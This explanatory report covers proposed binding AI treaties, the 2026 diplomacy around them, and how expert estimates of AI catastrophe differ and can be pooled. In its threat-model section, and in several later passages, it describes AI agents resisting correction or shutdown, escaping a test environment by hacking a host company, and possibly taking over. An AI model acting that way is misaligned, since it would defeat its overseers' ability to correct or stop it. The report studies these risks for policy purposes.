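# Binding international commitments and the disputed risk of AI catastrophe

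## What states would commit to, and against what risk

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at every kind of mental work. Many of the people who study or build these systems see some chance that humanity will permanently lose control of them. The size of that chance is disputed, with informed estimates ranging from almost zero to more than one half. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have nonetheless begun to propose international agreements to guard against the danger, a few of which would be legally binding.

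A government deciding whether to sign a binding AI treaty might consult three well-qualified advisers who put the probability of a disaster that kills everyone at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The treaty would stop the country's companies from training their largest models for years, perhaps decades. If the lowest estimate is right, signing may sacrifice a great deal of medical progress, economic growth and military advantage to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk. If the highest is right, not signing means accepting an even chance that everyone dies. The government cannot run an experiment before the signing date to find out which adviser to trust.

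Each adviser's number is a credence, a measure of how strongly a person believes a claim. It is not a frequency, because there are no past cases to count. Here, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. A cyberattack that cripples a country for a month would not count. Public estimates often use looser wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 10–25% estimate from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His estimate is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters from which people recover.

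### How people could lose control

Developers train a modern AI system instead of programming its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers or more until the system's outputs score well. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in circumstances unlike its training, and nobody can set its goal by hand. This matters little for a chatbot but more for agents, which work towards an objective for hours or days and can operate other computers. If training has given an agent an objective slightly different from the intended one, the agent would often achieve more of it by avoiding correction, because its developers would otherwise change the objective or switch the agent off.

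Developers can catch a weak system that behaves like this. The fear is of one good enough at planning, hacking and persuasion to keep people from stopping it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building such systems for now, think the AI could then cause human extinction, either deliberately, to prevent humans from making a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

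People who give low estimates can reject any link in this chain. They may doubt that training will produce stubborn goals, that tests will miss them, or that intelligence alone can defeat people who control armies and power stations. Events in 2026 bear only on the early links. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts how AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI that summer. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The episode is good evidence that agents can get past the barriers around a test, but much weaker evidence that an agent could hold out against people determined to shut it down.

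The danger would call for a treaty as well as national law because AI developed in one country could endanger others. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

### Two things people call a minority view

Commentators often call the fear of AI catastrophe a minority view, which can describe two very different situations. Suppose a government asks a hundred experts how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ninety might answer 0.1% and ten 50%, or all hundred might answer 5%. The average is about 5% either way.

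In the split poll, a minority of experts assign a high probability to catastrophe, and the government does not know whom to believe. The ten may have studied something the ninety have not, or they may have talked one another into their view. Finding out would be valuable because the two camps' estimates differ by a factor of 500. A government that signs on the advice of the ten also has to explain to the people burdened by the commitment why it overrode nine out of ten advisers.

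In the uniform poll, every expert thinks catastrophe will probably not happen but gives it a one-in-twenty chance. Since the experts agree, the difficulty is deciding how much to give up to prevent an unlikely total loss. Governments face milder versions of this problem whenever they set rules for dams or reactors. "Most experts don't expect this" is a serious reply to someone citing the split poll. It is worthless as a reply to the uniform poll, because governments regulate reactors even though most engineers don't expect any particular one to melt down.

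The government with three advisers faces both problems to some degree, because its advisers disagree enormously and two of the three think catastrophe will probably not happen.

### What "binding" means, and the ladder of obligations

International law has no legislature, so a state takes on a treaty duty only by consenting to it. It usually does so by signing the treaty and then ratifying it. In the United States, the formal treaty route requires approval by two thirds of the senators present. Once bound, a state must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, a state may withdraw on the treaty's own terms or with every party's agreement, and otherwise only in narrow circumstances.

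A binding commitment, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge, gives the other parties a legal claim. No world police force enforces that claim, but if one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend their own duties towards it, and an injured state may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so one that the United States and China decline to join places no duty on the two governments whose companies lead the field.

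How much a commitment requires of states is separate from whether it is legally binding, since states can bind themselves to something trivial or merely declare an intention to do something enormous. The proposals fall roughly into four levels, from least to most demanding.

| Rung | What the state owes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness obligations | To report serious AI incidents, share safety tests and help build tools for checking compliance | Staff, money and some secrecy; development goes on |
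| Conditional commitments | To limit development once an agreed trigger occurs, such as a model passing a set capability test | Little before the trigger; afterwards, whatever the limit costs |
| Compute caps | To keep every training run below a fixed amount of computation | What larger models would have brought in science, revenue and military power |
| Prohibition | To stop all work towards superintelligence, research included | The same, plus the burden of policing chips and scientists |

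Caps and prohibitions are both development limits, and most of the dispute is about them. Commitments can be ranked only roughly by how demanding they are, since a cap far above anything companies plan to train would be less burdensome than a reporting duty with intrusive inspections. The stricter commitments also depend on reporting, the least demanding one, because no government will cap its own companies without some way to check on its rival's.

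### The top rung: the MIRI draft

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, forbids each party to develop artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that capability, anyone who breaks the draft's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

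The draft's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Runs below 10^22 require neither. Further training of models that predate the treaty has a lower cap of 10^23. By the paper's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly downloadable models from 2025, took about four and five times the permitted maximum, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

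The parties would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory so that they could verify compliance with the ceiling. Only monitored facilities could house clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware at 2025 prices.

A cap on computation would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could stay within the 10^24 limit and build a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well, with interviews and whistleblower programmes to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to make such checks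 conceivable.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body beneath it. The halt would last until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe to build, potentially decades. States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, and if one of them continued development anyway, members could move from sanctions to disrupting its projects by other means. But treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so a state that never joined cannot be in breach, and members who sabotaged its data centres would need some other legal ground.

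The paper is fairly frank about the price. Its introduction concedes that the agreement would:

- forgo beneficial AI capabilities;
- open some pathways to authoritarian abuse;
- give up the American lead in AI;
- risk leaking sensitive information through inspections;
- impose costs on industry and financial markets.

The paper later adds that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that leaving existing chips in place might let a defecting state build quickly. It responds to the concern about authoritarianism by arguing that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. However, the introduction's list includes no figures, which readers would need to weigh the treaty against a 0.1% or a 5% risk.

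Scher and colleagues, who advocate the strictest commitments, accept that the political will for them does not exist. They propose that governments work up to them in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged states to agree by the end of 2026 on "do-not-cross" limits for AI, backed by enforcement, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They wanted bans on particular uses and behaviours, which would be narrower than the MIRI prohibition. States had not concluded such an agreement by early December 2026.

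In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, made a more modest request. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This belongs on the readiness rung because they asked for the means to slow down and left the decision about whether to do so for later.

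Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He said that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced agreement the same day. President Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were frightened, since they needed nobody's permission, and pointed out that they face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Liability does give companies a motive for caution, but Sacks's advice doesn't address the competitive pressure that the July signatories described, in which any company or country that slows alone expects the others to pass it.

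On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, along with the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This resembles a conditional commitment, but crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre notes.

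Company pledges can use the word "binding" loosely. On 29 September AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which Trump also signed. The commentator Görgen (2026) observes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. In November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada's office published. They committed to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publishing the non-sensitive results. These commitments closely match readiness duties, but the declaration creates no treaty obligation.

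The record of agreements between Washington and Beijing is thin but growing. Talks between the two presidents earlier in the year ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). At their September summit, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American account matches, but Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

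Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports. The US side also announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how this would work.

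## How far expert estimates diverge, and why

Real people have given estimates similar to the imaginary advisers' 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Forecasters with excellent records have given median estimates (the middle answer when all are ranked) close to 0.1%. The median in the best-known survey of AI researchers was 5%, and some people who work full time on AI safety give figures well above 50%. The estimates differ partly because people answered different questions. The rest of the gap is real disagreement, which two months of organised argument barely reduced.

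### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led four large surveys of the field since 2016. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. The team asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely it was that AI would someday cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is very close to AI catastrophe as the term is used here. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares (2026) later used these figures as a baseline in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

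The mean is three times the median because a minority gave much higher figures. If one person in ten moves from 5% to 80%, the mean rises by 7.5 points and the median does not change. The researchers' answers therefore resemble both the uniform poll and the split poll. At least half of them put the risk at 5% or more, mostly well below 50%, and a smaller number give it a high probability.

Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so the results could be biased in either direction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If enough sceptics did the same, the survey's 5% figure is too high.

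In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace mainly answers the opposite worry, that alarmed researchers were especially likely to take the survey. Her invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. People who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That check can't detect people who, like Dietterich, stayed away because they had a view, but it would take a great many of them to change the median. Suppose a tenth of the 17,000 or so non-respondents refused on principle and would all have answered below 5%, while the others resembled the people who replied. The true median would then fall at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where, by Grace's account, the answer was still 5%.

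### How wording and format move the answer

Grace's team gave three versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups. The median was 5% for AI advances in general and 5% for AI advances within the next hundred years, but 10% when the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. These answers are inconsistent as the view of a single population, because losing control is one of the ways AI could end in extinction or disempowerment and can't be more likely than all of the ways together. Naming the mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Respondents also favour round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median directly from 5% to 10%. A difference between 5% in one survey and 10% in another is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

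Estimates may depend heavily on the format of the answer. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their estimates as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than under the usual prompt. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

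Grace doubts that researchers who typed 5% meant such a tiny risk. She argues that someone thinking in whole percentages would have typed 0 or 1, and that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. Both points are fair. The lightning example may also have lowered answers, just as a percentage box may raise them, so the experiment gives equal reason to distrust very low estimates and high ones. Grace also concedes that the surveys can't separate literal extinction from severe disempowerment, and suspects that many respondents had disempowerment in mind.

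### Different catastrophes, different respondents

Unlike most surveys from 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers AI catastrophe. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause a disaster by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

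A disaster on that scale would kill over 800 million people and still fall far short of extinction. But if AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would be an AI catastrophe and would not count. So the panel's figures could be too high or too low for the purposes of a treaty against AI catastrophe.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths when it surveyed 111 national-security practitioners between April and July 2026. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 40% of respondents gave such an event at least a 5% chance by 2050, but this figure doesn't show how far above 5% their estimates went. A third of respondents also expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years. This sounds closer to AI catastrophe, though some may have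 pictured a single rogue program that nobody can recall but that humanity could live with.

The practitioners are worth hearing because many have held the kind of government job that would involve negotiating or verifying a treaty. Among those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the announcement from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's campaign group, and notes that the survey closed before that summer's loss-of-control incidents.

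The broadest definition of catastrophe comes from a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees its collective results in between. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The breadth of the definition makes this result look far more alarming than anything above. According to the University of Queensland (2026), more than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count, so these numbers have almost no bearing on extinction.

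Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

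The question did not mention AI, so those figures include the risk from nuclear war and every other cause. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment fairly likely and not necessarily bad. The bigger problem is that people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, so they were unlikely to be invited. Nobody can say how much of the gap between 5% and 25% reflects expertise rather than this selection effect.

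Kestin and Soares show how strong self-selection can be. In March 2026 Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book about AI extinction, followed by a discussion and questions. Eighty-nine attendees answered a close copy of Grace's question before and after the event. Their median answer was already in the 40–60% band before the talk, and it was in the 60–80% band by the end. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The expert group is small, but the contrast suggests that newcomers' estimates depend heavily on whom they heard last.

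| Respondents | Outcome and horizon | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, March 2026 (Kestin and Soares) | As in 2023, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median band 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
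| Expert panel, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 111 security practitioners, April–July 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology) | AI causes at least 10 million deaths, by 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5% |
| 272 experts, Delphi study (MIT) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or collapse of democracy, within five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

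### A main worry is not a probability

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers online, without asking for probabilities. They received 4,260 usable responses from about 99,500 invitations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk when asked which one thing worried them most, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs.

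This 3% is not comparable with the 5% from Grace's survey, because it is a share of people rather than a probability. A researcher who considers AI misinformation practically certain and extinction 5% likely can sensibly name misinformation. If all 4,260 held those beliefs and answered this way, nobody would name extinction, but the median estimate would still be 5%. Someone else might name extinction while thinking it only 1% likely, because it would be so much worse than anything else on the list.

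The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, who did most of the sorting, gives the full breakdown of 3,718 written replies. Existential risk accounts for 3.4%, but "alignment and control" has its own category with 4.0% and "disempowerment" another with 1.0%. Up to 8.4% of replies thus mention something on the road to AI catastrophe, compared with 10.6% for the most common worry of all. (The true share may be smaller, because one reply could go into as many as three categories.)

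O'Donovan and colleagues would say that surveys shouldn't collect probabilities. They think Grace's approach treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. That is a reasonable complaint about how people quote the 5%, but it doesn't show that researchers think the risk is small, because the team never asked them. The worry ranking does suggest that a government wanting to act on researchers' most pressing concerns would start with misuse.

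Policy preferences also need careful interpretation, because researchers can favour a slowdown for different reasons. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of that majority may think catastrophe is likely. Others may put the risk at 2% and find that intolerable, or want a slowdown to protect jobs.

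### What individuals said in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post prompted similar statements from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected these statements, few of which can be used directly in a calculation.

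Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, came closest. He gave a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The word "could" is ambiguous, since a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone is less alarming than a 10% chance that it does so. If he meant the latter, which is the natural reading, his estimate is much higher than the same percentage by 2100. A 10% risk that recurred every decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. Hubinger may not expect it to recur, though, because the danger might be concentrated in the years when companies first build superhuman systems.

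The Jerusalem Post reports in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that by November Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. People can check a forecast with such a short horizon, but "potential" doesn't specify a probability, so a 2027 without a takeover would be only weak evidence against him.

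At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put the chance below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping people out. His figure is about a thousandth of Hubinger's or Nanda's, though all three know the technology well.

Other sceptics give reasons but no number. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman says it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. Lists of estimates tend to leave out sceptics like him, so they overstate how alarmed the field is. A viral resignation has a similar effect, because it prompts worried colleagues to speak up but gives a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% little reason to post anything.

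### Why informed people still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together to debate. In the summer of 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paired specialists with "superforecasters", people with exceptional results in earlier forecasting contests. Participants had to write out their reasoning and try to persuade one another. The median AI specialist still put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For an AI-caused disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

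The follow-up, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, all of them specialists, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After two months, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

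The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. In a good crux, the camps expect different answers, and the answer matters to them. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the camps by about one percentage point.

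It is easy to see why so little would change. A sceptic can watch an agent copy itself onto a rented server in 2029 and still doubt that it could defeat a government determined to switch it off. A concerned participant can see every test find no danger and still suspect that the dangerous systems will arrive in 2035. But people were guessing in 2023 how they would react, and such guesses can be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that many observers revised their forecasts in November 2026 after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, although he also found many sceptics.

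*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) is the journal account of the collaboration. The researchers found little sign that misunderstanding or lack of effort explained the disagreement. The camps differed mostly in their long-run expectations and general outlook. Sceptics believed that threats to a whole species are rare and that societies tend to change slowly, and they wanted strong evidence before abandoning this view. The concerned camp thought that history offers little guidance about machines more capable than people.

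The two camps were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) described this as one of the project's surprises. Because the question covered more than extinction, the numbers don't show that sceptics expect extinction eventually. But many of them evidently doubt that the danger will come soon more than they doubt that it exists.

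The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either outlook is or separate outlook from occupation. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid shutdown and gather resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

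Ignorance might explain some of the low estimates, although people who find a theory implausible also have less reason to read about it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for two months and their estimate stayed at 0.12%.

The pace of progress is a more concrete point of dispute. The experts on the 2026 panel put the risk five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, so two people who agree about everything else could differ fivefold because only one expects superhuman AI by 2030. Among the summit attendees, the date they expected human-level AI correlated only weakly with their estimate of risk (−0.25). However, most of them expected it by 2035, so there was little variation in dates to explain differences in their estimates.

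Much of the argument about pace is over whether AI can take over AI research and so speed up its own development. In August and September 2025, Field, with Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more doubtful than those at the leading companies that it would produce explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work somewhere that bets on rapid progress.

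Klainerman, one of the doubters, argues that current AI systems improve against targets that people choose, and that no such target leads from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to make life from simple chemicals, in which scientists can produce many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He accepts that AI has produced remarkable proofs, but still expects the big advances in AI design to come from humans for the foreseeable future.

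If he is right, a sudden runaway is unlikely and low estimates for the next decade look more sensible. But people could also lose control of a system that human engineers had improved step by step, if it became capable enough, so his argument is more a reason to expect the danger later than to rule it out.

Forecasters also disagree about how people would respond to AI-driven disasters. On the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with the median expert's 62%. In their written reasons, some panel members expected early disasters to push governments to take protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident.

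This makes low estimates harder to use in an argument against a treaty. A forecaster who says 1% because governments will surely step in has already included the benefit of intervention, and may well give a higher figure if told to assume there will be none. Kestin and Soares removed this ambiguity by telling their audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Grace's question did not specify whether they would, so her 5% mixes researchers' views about AI with their guesses about what governments will do.

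## Combining divergent estimates into one probability

A government weighing a treaty's costs against its benefits would find one probability easier to use than ten. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one using a fixed rule. But common rules can produce very different results from the same probabilities, and when experts disagree as much as they do about AI, the choice of rule can determine whether the treaty looks worthwhile.

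Suppose n experts give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. These are the usual ways to pool them:

- The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9. The pooled odds are O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

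In an invented panel, ten experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90%. The mean is 18.4%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 5.8%. The two highest estimates contribute 14 of the mean's 18.4 percentage points. Without the 90% estimate, the mean would be 10.4%.

If the most sceptical expert moves from 0.1% to 0.0001% (one in a million), the mean falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The odds-based pool drops to 3.0%, because dividing one expert's odds by 1,000 divides the pooled odds by the tenth root of 1,000, which is about 2. If the treaty were worth signing only if the probability exceeded 4%, this revision would reverse the odds-based recommendation, even though the expert already opposed signing.

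| Rule | Panel of ten | Same panel, lowest answer cut to 0.0001% | Ninety experts at 0.1%, ten at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.4% | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column is the split poll from the start of the report. If a hundred experts all answer 5%, every rule gives 5%. The mean is therefore nearly the same for the split poll and the uniform poll, while the median and the odds-based pool for the split poll stay close to the ninety sceptics' estimates. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much a high credence held by a minority should count.

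### What the rules take for granted

The mean is exactly right if one expert has the correct estimate and the government has no idea which. Picking an expert at random and trusting that person's estimate would then give an overall 18.4% chance of catastrophe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean in a similar case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener can't tell whom to trust. The mean there is 5.5%, and the odds-based pool is 3.2%.

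A sceptic has almost no influence on the mean. If the panel member with the lowest estimate declared catastrophe impossible, the mean would fall from 18.36% to 18.35%. That is reassuring if the sceptic is merely stubborn, but a serious fault if the sceptic has found a real reason why catastrophe can't happen.

Pooling odds goes wrong in the opposite direction, by taking tiny probabilities at face value. An estimate of one in a million is strong evidence if the expert has allowed for being mistaken, but often the expert has reported a calculation without asking how likely it was to be wrong. An estimate of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other nine experts think. Surveys with a percentage box make it easy to enter zero, so an analyst has to replace zeros with some small number, and the table shows how much the result can depend on the number chosen.

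The odds-based pool handles new evidence better than the mean does. If a test result doubles every expert's odds of catastrophe, the pool rises from 5.8% to 10.9%, whether the government updates before or after pooling the estimates. The mean depends on the order. It is 23.9% if the government updates each estimate before averaging, and 31.0% if it updates the average instead.

None of these rules accounts for whether the experts have seen the same evidence. Suppose two people both start at 1%, and each learns of a different, independent finding that multiplies the odds by ten. Each then reports about 9%, and every rule returns 9%, but somebody who knew both findings would say 50%. If both people had learned of the same finding, 9% would be correct.

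Forecasters sometimes try to correct for separate evidence by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability further from 50%. Here that would make the estimate worse. A power of 1.5 turns the 9% into 3%, because the correction assumes a starting point of 50% and these two people started at 1%. For AI catastrophe, people also disagree about the starting point.

On about 850 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, pooling odds scored better than averaging probabilities, though giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule for combining them. But few everyday forecasting questions divide people between one in a million and 90%, and the choice of rule matters most when estimates are that far apart.

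### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are reliably better than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at the research institute Resources for the Future, developed a method for measuring how well each expert performs. Experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

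The method scores each expert's ranges on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the results would be if the expert's stated probabilities were right, so an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time scores badly. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving a very wide one. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then uses the weights to average the experts' full distributions.

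Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested performance weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies because it gave narrower ranges, though its statistical accuracy was slightly lower. They also shuffled answers among the members of each panel, which should change little if good performance is luck. The real panels showed far bigger differences between experts than luck could produce.

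A government can't identify the experts who forecast better by reputation. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

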